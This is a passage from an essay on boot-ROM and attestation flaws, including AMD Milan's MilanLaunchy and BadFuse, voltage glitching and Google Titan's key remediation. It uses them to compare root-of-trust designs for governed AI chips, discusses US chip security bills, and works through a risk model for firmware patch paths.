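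The chain runs downwards so that a server with new firmware can keep signing as an older version until its customers are ready to accept the new one. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a talk for Linux developers, distinguishes the version that is running, the minimum version the server has committed to, and the version it reports. The reported version determines the signing key and can be lower than the other two. A customer who starts refusing version 2 will therefore also turn away some repaired servers until their operators raise the reported version.

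The customer decides which versions to accept, and the scheme fails if they accept a flawed one. To check a report, the customer gets a certificate from AMD for that chip and version. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD's server creates each certificate on request, so certificates for flawed versions remain available. Buhren and colleagues had suggested that AMD stop issuing those, which would protect customers who don't follow security news. AMD instead tells customers which versions to require. For example, its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which covers an unrelated flaw, gives the minimum version number that a report should show on each processor family.

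Attestation also helps with EntrySign, the flaw in AMD's microcode checks. AMD says the flaw is in the ROM code that loads microcode patches. MiTAC Computing, a server maker, tells its customers that a virtual machine can use its attestation report to verify that the server has the fix.

### When the Milan remedy holds

Shen and Qin consider AMD's remedy effective against MilanLaunchy on its own, for reasons that don't apply to every ROM flaw. The flaw on Milan gives the attacker control only when the decrypted firmware begins to run. By then the ROM has derived the secret for the old version and blocked access to the root secret. If the attacker had taken over the ROM itself, as on the Tegra X1, they could have read the root secret before it was blocked and computed the keys for every version.

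The root secret must also stay hidden afterwards, but Milan's did not, because the firmware can write to the secret fuses. Shen and Qin call this flaw BadFuse and found two independent ways to recover the root secret with it. AMD had designed checks that detect changes to the stored value, which would have made one of these attacks much harder, but left the checks switched off on Milan. An attacker with the root secret can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released.

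Shen and Qin reported BadFuse on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action, because an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This is a weak argument. MilanLaunchy will work on every Milan chip for as long as the chip lasts. AMD's remedy made it harmless only by keeping the root secret from old firmware, and BadFuse gives old firmware that secret.

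A customer can no longer tell from an attestation report whether a Milan server is running repaired firmware or an attacker has forged the report. Another firmware update wouldn't change this, since the attacker would remove it. Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the fuses and removing an option that lets the chip trust a different root key. They tested only Milan, so later generations may already be safe.

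Physical attacks had defeated the remedy even earlier. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), researchers disturbed the supply voltage of AMD's security processor while its ROM was running. They gained control of the processor and extracted the secrets used to derive the keys for all firmware versions. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, which includes Milan, and ran automatically after initial measurements. AMD excludes such attacks from its threat model, which may be reasonable when the chips belong to a cloud company that customers can audit. But a regulator relying on Milan's version-bound keys to govern a chip would have lost their protection in the year AMD introduced them.

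AMD offered even less for products without version-bound keys, such as the Threadripper PRO 59x5WX, which has the same faulty ROM. It recommends that owners use whatever controls their computers have to prevent changes to the flash. Shen and Qin warn that a dishonest supplier could plant persistent malicious code on such a machine before delivery, and that the machine would still start normally. Rewriting the flash with the official image removes the code. This is sound advice for a buyer who fears the supplier, but it doesn't help a regulator stop the buyer from tampering with the machine.

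Milan also keeps the old lifetime key so that it can run virtual machines made for earlier versions of SEV. Those machines do not benefit from the remedy.

### How Google's Titan regains trust

Titan is a security chip that Google designed for its servers and Chromebooks. In a server, it sits between the main processor and the flash that holds the start-up firmware, and it keeps the server from starting until it has checked that firmware. The article *Securing the Boot Process* lists the steps Titan takes first. Its processor runs code from a boot ROM, and the chip tests its own memory, including the ROM, for tampering. Titan then verifies its own updatable firmware and mixes a hash identifying that firmware into its keys before loading it.

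*Securing the Boot Process* calls the way Google recovers from a firmware bug "remediation". Each Titan chip has its own secret, set at the factory, and its keys depend on both that secret and the hash of its firmware. Fixing a bug changes the hash, so every updated chip gets new keys. Google then issues certificates that only updated chips can use. Its systems can reject any old key that an attacker copied through the bug, and can withhold passwords and other secrets from servers that haven't updated.

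Titan ties keys to the exact code, whereas AMD ties them to a version number. Shen and Qin suggest a similar approach to Titan's for AMD, because firmware that merely claims a high version would then get the wrong keys. This would have blocked one of their two ways of extracting the root secret. But updated chips could no longer sign as older versions, and AMD could no longer publish several releases under one version number.

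Google's method is for bugs in updatable firmware, and it would cover only some ROM flaws. The ROM runs before Titan checks the firmware, so an attacker who controls the ROM's execution could supply the hash of the repaired firmware and receive the repaired firmware's keys. Google would then issue a certificate to a compromised chip. The memory test wouldn't detect this, because the ROM would still contain the flawed code that Google had put there. The method would work if the attacker took over only after the chip had derived its keys, as with MilanLaunchy, or if separate hardware measured the firmware without relying on the ROM.

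Google also owns the servers and wants them repaired, so it can update them all itself.

### A holder who wants the chip broken

The holder of a governed AI chip may want to keep the flaw, because a fix would restore a rule that the flaw lets them escape. They won't install the fix unless having an unpatched chip is worse for them than following the rule. Nintendo's online bans created this kind of incentive for owners who cared about playing online.

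An expiring licence won't do if the flaw lets the holder skip the licence check, so the regulator needs something that somebody else controls:

- An AI developer can refuse to send its encrypted model to a chip that can't prove it has the fix.
- A cloud company can refuse to connect the chip to its network.
- The maker can withhold repairs and new chips from customers whose existing chips are unpatched.

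None of this matters much to a holder who can work offline with the chips they already have. Export controls and treaties target such holders, so the regulator also needs legal penalties.

A holder with many chips can also patch only some of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 accelerators and needs 100 of them for work that requires accepted attestations. It can patch those 100 and leave the other 900 broken, and every report anyone sees will pass. The regulator therefore has to demand a current report from every chip on its register, whether or not the chip uses any service, and treat a missing report as a failure. Even then, a chip could run approved firmware for the report and unapproved firmware the rest of the time, since its holder can reinstall the old version at any time. Frequent requests at unpredictable times would make this harder.

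The regulator also has to choose the minimum version and the deadline. A short deadline penalizes honest owners who need to test an update before installing it on expensive equipment, while a long one gives dishonest holders more time to exploit the flaw. A reasonable approach would be to refuse old versions first for the most sensitive uses, such as receiving another company's model, and for all other uses later.

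### When the holder has copied the identity key

All of these refusals assume that only a repaired chip can sign as one, which is false if the flaw let the holder copy the chip's identity key or the root secret from which the chip derives it. The holder can then sign a report on an ordinary computer, stating the newest version and whatever firmware hash the regulator expects. Sending a fresh random number each time doesn't prevent this, because the holder can sign that too. In the 1,000-accelerator example, one computer with 1,000 copied keys could answer for the whole register while none of the chips ran approved firmware.

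Version-bound keys can't repair this, because the holder can compute the key for each new version as soon as the maker releases it. AMD's certificate server would even help, since its specification lets customers fetch certificates in advance for versions that don't exist yet. (The same document also lists an error for versions above the latest, so it isn't clear how far ahead the server will go.)

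If a regulator knows which AMD chips have leaked their keys, it would do better to keep its own list of rejected chip identifiers, which also appear in attestation reports, than to rely on certificate revocation. A standard revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero. Revoking the certificate that signs all the chip certificates for a product would affect every owner of that product. AMD could stop issuing certificates for a single chip, but those it has already issued are valid for seven years.

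The regulator usually won't know that a key has been copied, because copying leaves no sign that a later report would show. It might notice a careless holder, for example if the same chip appeared in two places at once or supposedly did more work than one chip can do. A careful holder would avoid this by using each key for one chip and giving consistent answers.

The safe course is then to stop accepting attestations from all chips of the affected model, including those whose owners have done nothing wrong. These chips would still work, but not for uses that require attestation, so the maker should offer the owners replacements or compensation. If the chip has a second root of trust with separate keys that the flaw didn't expose, the regulator can rely on attestations from that instead.

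For chips that stay in use, the regulator has to check from outside the chip. Inspectors can count the chips, look for altered boards and seal the equipment. Meters that the holder doesn't control can record electricity use and network traffic, which would reveal a large training run at a site declared idle. These checks need access to the building, cost far more than reading a signed report, and don't reveal exactly what a chip is computing.

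Replacing the chips ends the problem if the new ones have a corrected ROM and new secrets. The regulator must also collect or destroy the old chips, because an accelerator with a broken boot ROM computes as fast as before.

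## Choosing a design for a governed AI chip

A determined holder of a chip can evade much of what a regulator does after the chip's security is broken, so most of the protection depends on what the designer decides before manufacture. The US Congress is close to passing a law on chip security features, and researchers have published several designs for governed AI chips since 2024. These designs are based on quite different assumptions about what will happen when somebody finds a flaw.

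### What the proposals ask of a root of trust

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, called for a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. It would stop the chip if either check failed. CNAS also addressed repair, writing that users of a chip with flawed firmware or software would have "no choice but to update".

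This approach doesn't cover the module's own boot ROM. An isolated module also can't detect that a newer version exists. It would have to get the minimum version from something it receives regularly, most likely the licence. A holder whose exploit skips the licence check would then also avoid the update.

O'Gara and colleagues were more worried about time. Factories are producing growing numbers of chips without governance features, so O'Gara's team puts a high value on methods that makers can add to existing chips. The team considers major redesigns less promising because these could take several years to reach production. But a chip that gains a licence check through new firmware keeps its old ROM and any flaws in it. O'Gara and colleagues list whether existing secure boot is suitable for protecting licences as an open question.

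Checking a chip's location also depends on the root of trust. In one method, servers in known places send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. If the owner can read the chip's signing key, a second chip somewhere else can reply in its place. A ROM flaw that exposes the key therefore defeats location checks along with licences.

Petrie's 2025 proposal replaces the single module with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's ordinary firmware. It then waits for a licence that the regulator has signed for that number. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, and each operation subtracts from it. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small job the chip needs, such as routing data. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use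 at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

Petrie treats everything outside a block as untrusted, including the processor that carries its messages. A holder who takes over the boot ROM could load any firmware and still not have a licence, so this is the only one of these proposals that a boot ROM flaw does not directly threaten.

However, the blocks are permanent too. Petrie hard-wires the regulator's public key into each block and describes no way to repair a block after manufacture. He relies instead on having thousands of blocks on each chip. This is a strong defence against physical attacks, because someone who disturbs the voltage or edits the circuits has to succeed thousands of times on every chip. Because it does not protect against a design mistake that every copy shares, Petrie suggests putting several kinds of block on one chip. Some would use different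 signature algorithms, some a stored counter in place of random numbers, and some no cryptography at all.

Some researchers doubt that verification belongs on the AI chip itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security problems are "uniquely severe" when the same chip runs a workload and verifies it. To tighten the security features, a maker might have to delay or replace the whole chip, which it has commercial reasons not to do. The security experts interviewed for the paper often said that a dedicated security region would help, but one said that the security community had broken every such module it had obtained.

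The alternative is to put the verification hardware in a separate device outside the AI chip. If that device's boot ROM has a flaw, an inspector could replace the device without touching the accelerators.

### Where the US bills stand in December 2026

The main US bill on the subject is the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which is meant to stop companies smuggling AI chips to China. The Senate version, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, required location verification in every covered chip before export. It also required the Commerce Department to study stronger features, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips function.

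Later versions of the Chip Security Act are less strict. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version does not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch.

The most detailed recent text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted an exported AI chip. The mechanism could be a location check in software or firmware, a periodic on-site audit, or a trusted American company's statement that all its chips are accounted for. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or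 a location feature that needs hardware changes.

Neither the 2025 bill nor the June 2026 amendment requires a chip's security features to be updatable. The amendment comes closest in describing how companies might report a mechanism that fails to confirm a chip's location. Commerce would have to allow a reasonable time to "verify or repair" the mechanism. From two years after enactment, Commerce could require stronger mechanisms, but only when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad. A chip already installed at its destination could keep its old mechanism.

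By November the Senate's defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, although the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include all three in the final package. Her sources said the bills had changed little. Congress still had to release and pass the final text, so the provisions on updates could still change.

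An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But that same week, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of its processors for government audits.

Software and audits may well be enough to catch smugglers. Nvidia can update its software, and an auditor who counts chips in a building doesn't depend on their firmware. But neither method limits what a chip computes, so enforcing a rule on large training runs, or a treaty between rivals, would require a stronger mechanism inside the chip or beside it.

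### Three holders

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how hostile the chip's holder is. The definitions, which O'Gara and colleagues reproduce, depend on how much an attacker will spend and how much they mind being caught. Three typical holders illustrate how these differences affect the design of a root of trust.

- **A cooperative cloud company** installs fixes and has no wish to evade the rule. The danger comes from intruders, dishonest employees and thieves.
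- **A covert cheat** will pay for an exploit but must appear to comply, because it needs new chips, customers or a clean legal record.
- **A state with a laboratory** can open chips, extract their ROMs and employ people to search the code for years. It may also try to steal signing keys, and it may not care who finds out.

A chip maker often can't tell trustworthy customers from untrustworthy ones at the time of sale. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that was a major Nvidia customer, helped to provide restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist in November 2026. Every chip of a given model has the same ROM, so the designer has to choose one with the worst likely customer in mind.

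### Four designs

The designs below differ in who can change the start-up code and how many parts an attacker has to break.

- **Fixed ROM only.** The ROM does all the start-up work, including recovery, and nobody can change it after manufacture.
- **Small ROM with an updatable first stage.** The ROM checks one signature and hands over, as in OpenTitan. The maker can replace everything after that.
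- **ROM with a patch path under joint signatures.** Any two of the maker, the regulator and an independent laboratory can approve a patch, which the ROM burns into fuses.
- **Several independent roots.** Two or more circuits have separate code and separate keys, and each can stop the chip from computing.

| Design | Cooperative cloud | Covert cheat | State with a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ROM only | Tolerable if an attack needs access to the machine | One flaw frees every chip permanently | Fails when the laboratory finds a flaw |
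| Small ROM, updatable first stage | Good, because the cloud installs fixes | Good only if the cheat has a reason to update | Fails a little later, because there is less code to search |
| Patch path, joint signatures | Repairs the most, if the cloud trusts the signers | The cheat refuses the patch | Patches reveal flaws, and signing keys become targets |
| Several independent roots | Works without any action, but a faulty root can stop an honest chip | Best of the four | Best of the four, but still needs inspection |

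For a cooperative cloud company, the first two designs differ mainly in how the company could respond to a mistake. With a fixed ROM, it would have to replace its chips or guard them more closely. With an updatable first stage, it could fix most mistakes overnight. The patch path would also let it fix the ROM, but a company that trusts its regulator less than its own security staff may not want a patch path.

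Independent roots have a different drawback for this company. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in his blocks could stop legitimate use. If somebody destroyed every copy of the regulator's signing keys, all the chips would stop permanently. He suggests keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre.

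The ranking changes if the chip's owner is cheating covertly, because the owner decides whether to install a fix. An updatable first stage and a patch path both help only if the owner installs the fix. Independent roots need no cooperation after the sale, and they also protect against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

The second root could be a processor on the AI chip itself, its memory or the network card, all of which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers. A processor on the chip can monitor what the chip is doing and is harder to tamper with. A network card usually has a simpler design than a server's main processor, and Amazon's Nitro system already uses such cards to keep its customers' virtual machines apart.

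A root of trust on the card could come from another company, so it would be less likely to share a flaw with the accelerator's ROM. The regulator could also have the card replaced if its ROM turned out to be flawed. But someone trying to cheat could swap it for an ordinary card, so the accelerator would need a hardware gate that opens only when the approved card is present.

In the first three designs, a state that finds one flaw in the ROM can use it against every chip. With Petrie's blocks, the state must repeat physical work thousands of times per chip, unless it finds a mistake common to all the blocks.

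Petrie's licences also cover a state that openly refuses to comply. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place, so each block stops working unless it receives a new licence. However, a state that keeps its chips under guard has years to try to bypass the licensing, and only inspectors or outside intelligence could discover that it had succeeded.

### When a patch path is worth having

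Of the four designs, the patch path is the one that gives new people power over the chip's most trusted code. Whether that is worth accepting depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that someone finds a usable ROM flaw while the chips are in service
- *r*, the share of such flaws that a patch can reach
- *u*, the share of chips whose holders install the patch
- *q*, the chance that someone abuses the patch path itself

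Without a patch path, the risk to a given chip is *p*. With one, patching removes the part *p* × *r* × *u* and the path adds *q*:

risk with a patch path = *p* × (1 − *r* × *u*) + *q*

So the patch path lowers the total risk if *p* × *r* × *u* is greater than *q*. The values in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI chips.

| Case | *p* | *r* | *u* | Patch path wins if *q* is below |
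|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 16.2% |
| Most holders refuse the patch | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| Small, heavily tested ROM | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7% |
| Same small ROM, most holders refuse | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Large ROM with USB recovery | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 43.2% |
| Signed patches that load late in start-up | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.4% |

Because the three factors multiply, a low value for any one of them is enough to defeat the case for patching. The designer has some control over *p* and *r*, but the holder controls *u*, so a patch path can be justified for a chip in one company's data centre but not for the same chip in another's.

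The record of existing repair mechanisms doesn't support a very low *q*. Attackers could forge AMD's microcode patches, untrusted programs could use NXP's patch circuit, and old firmware could write to the fuses in AMD's Milan processors. These cases don't establish a percentage, but a designer who claims that a new patch path carries less than a 2% risk over its lifetime would need strong evidence. If *q* is not very low, the patch path probably passes the test for cooperative clouds with a ROM of ordinary size, but probably fails it for holders who would refuse the patch.

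Deciding whether to allow patches burned at the factory is much easier. Every chip still on the production line gets the patch, so *u* is 1. If the factory locks the fuses before shipping, *q* covers only abuse inside the factory. These patches can't help chips already sold, but patch fuses cost so little that any of the four designs should include some.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Adding the two risks counts some chips twice, namely those that would suffer both an unpatched flaw and an abused patch path. If the two events are independent, the threshold is slightly different:

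*q* < *p* × *r* × *u* / (1 − *p* + *p* × *r* × *u*)

The threshold then rises from 16.2% to 18.8% with the starting values, from 1.8% to 2.5% when most holders refuse, and from 43% to 68% for the large ROM. Simple addition therefore biases the comparison slightly against patching, and strongly when a flaw is likely.

But the events may not be independent. If the ROM uses the same code to check patches and firmware, one error in that code could compromise both checks. In that case, a high *p* means a high *q*, and the correction above is too generous.

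The calculation also gives the two harms equal weight. A flaw mostly helps chip holders who want to break the rule, while a malicious patch could stop or spy on honest companies' chips. If a malicious patch would do three times as much harm as a flaw, the threshold for the starting values falls to 5.4%. A government that considers a rival's uncontrolled training run the greater danger would set a higher threshold.

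The average in *u* causes a more serious problem. According to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its shipments of these chips. But if a fleet of that size existed and 90% of it were patched, nearly 88,000 chips would remain unpatched. Petrie designed his blocks to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

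The unpatched chips wouldn't be a random sample either. If 95% of chips belong to companies that install every patch and the rest to cheats who install none, *u* is 0.95 across the fleet but zero for the cheats' chips, where the rule matters most. On those chips, the patch path has no benefit to offset *q*.

Some rules fail even when nearly every chip is patched. O'Gara and colleagues describe limits on how many chips can work together, which would stop someone from joining small clusters into a large one. A few compromised chips might be enough to get around such a limit by passing averaged training results between supposedly separate clusters. To enforce the limit, the regulator needs to know whether any chip in the building is unpatched.

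The model also omits time. If an attacker secretly uses a flaw for two years before the maker learns of it, a patch can't undo what the attacker did in those years or take back any keys the attacker copied.

### How long flaws take to appear

The hardest input to estimate is *p*. One approach is to compare how long known flaws took to become public with how long AI chips stay in use.

| Chip | First sold | Flaw made public | Delay |
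|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Milan | 2021 | November 2021 | Under a year |
| Nvidia Tegra X1 | 2015 | April 2018 | About 3 years |
| Apple A12 | 2018 | June 2026 | Nearly 8 years |
| Apple A5 | 2011 | September 2019 | About 8½ years |

Petrie assumes that AI chips are in use for five years when he estimates how many licences a regulator would issue, but this is a planning figure rather than a measurement. A company that can always buy newer chips may retire old ones sooner, while a holder under export controls has a strong reason to keep them running.

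If a chip stays in use for five years, the Milan and Tegra X1 flaws became public soon enough to matter, but the two Apple flaws did not. Over eight years, the A12's flaw would also count. However, the time to disclosure depends heavily on the starting date. The checkm8 flaw was also in the A11, which was only two years old when axi0mX published it. The Tegra X1 had contained its flaw since 2015, but the flaw became public about a year after Nintendo began selling the Switch in 2017.

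Apple's two flaws cover nine generations of processor, from the A5 to the A13. Only the A9, A10 and A11 had been on sale for less than five years when their flaw became public. Three out of nine is close to the 0.3 in the starting values but does not confirm it, because it counts chips instead of flaws.

Checkm8 broke all three of those chips, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The nine are also grouped together only because hackers broke them all. Adding the A14 and later chips, on which usbliter8 does not work, would lower the share. Calculating a real rate requires a full list of boot ROMs, including unbroken ones, and the number of years each has been exposed to serious attackers. Nobody appears to have published such a list.

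The date of public disclosure is also a poor guide to when a flaw became dangerous. Attackers could have found checkm8 a year before its release, and no attack on Milan's flaw was published until more than four years after AMD disclosed it.

It is also unclear whether AI chips will follow the pattern of phones and consoles. Few hobbyists own a data-centre accelerator, so fewer people will probably look for flaws. But those who do may have a government budget, and tools such as Mjolnir have made searching cheaper than it was when hackers studied the A5. *CNAS* proposed a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of today's AI chips. A few years of results from such a prize would be better evidence about *p* than the record of old iPhones.

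### Comparing the designs with the same numbers

Even with uncertain inputs, a comparison can show which designs depend on the holder's cooperation. The next table uses illustrative numbers, starting with *p* = 0.3 for a fixed ROM. It assumes that a small ROM moves half of the potential flaws into code that the maker can update, and that the patch path reaches 60% of flaws and carries a 2% risk of abuse. The fourth design has two fixed roots, and the table assumes that a fifth of the 30% risk comes from code or circuits that they share.

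| Design | Risk if 90% of chips get fixes | Risk if 10% get fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ROM only | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Small ROM, updatable first stage | 16.5% | 28.5% |
| ROM with a patch path | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Two independent roots | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The figure for two roots comes from a 6% chance of a shared flaw, which breaks both, and a 24% chance that each root has a flaw of its own:

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.114

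The small ROM and the patch path are almost equally good when holders install fixes. The small ROM gives nobody new signing power, so it is the better choice unless the chip needs a large ROM. When holders refuse fixes, the patch path is slightly worse than having no repair.

The two roots do equally well in both columns because nobody has to install anything. But their advantage depends on the assumption about shared flaws, and would largely disappear if most of the 30% came from common code.

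The same arithmetic shows the limits of adding roots against a state. Suppose its laboratory has a 90% chance of finding a flaw in any one ROM, and again a fifth of that comes from shared parts. Two roots reduce the risk from 90% to about 61%, and three reduce it to about 49%. No number of roots can reduce it below 18%, the chance of finding a flaw in the shared parts. Spending on separate engineers, code and algorithms for each root would reduce the risk more than spending on further copies.

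### Which design to choose

For an AI chip that will go to many kinds of customer, the best design combines a small ROM and an updatable first stage with a second, independent root that can stop the computing units. The small ROM handles ordinary mistakes at little cost. Updates can't help when the chip's holder wants to keep the flaw, so the second root covers that case. Both ROMs should have patch fuses that the factory can use and then lock.

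A patch path that stays open after sale is harder to recommend for every chip. It suits a cloud company that wants repairs and accepts the parties who can sign them. The maker could leave the path open on that company's chips and burn a fuse to close it on all others. The June 2026 House amendment would let Commerce vary its requirements by region and customer, so a rule that made this distinction would fit US law if Congress keeps that provision.

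For a treaty between rival states, Petrie's mixed blocks are the most promising on-chip option, because they don't rely on the main firmware and they make physical attacks expensive on every chip. But they exist only on paper, and the parties couldn't repair a flaw common to all the blocks. The parties should therefore also use verification devices outside the chips, which inspectors can replace, and visits to the buildings where the chips are.

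A new design doesn't help with the chips already in data centres. For those, regulators could soon introduce firmware licences, location software and audits. Firmware licences and location software depend on boot ROMs that outsiders have had little chance to examine, so a regulator should decide how often to audit on the assumption that one of those ROMs will fail.

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate security for its module. If they started in early 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and early 2031, and older chips would stay in use for years after that. Congress could shorten the wait by expanding the reviews it is about to order from Commerce. The June amendment already calls for Commerce to assess whether each method might introduce new vulnerabilities and what it would cost to defeat it on a large scale. It should also call for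 Commerce to assess how the maker would repair the method after export and what would happen if the holder refused the repair.
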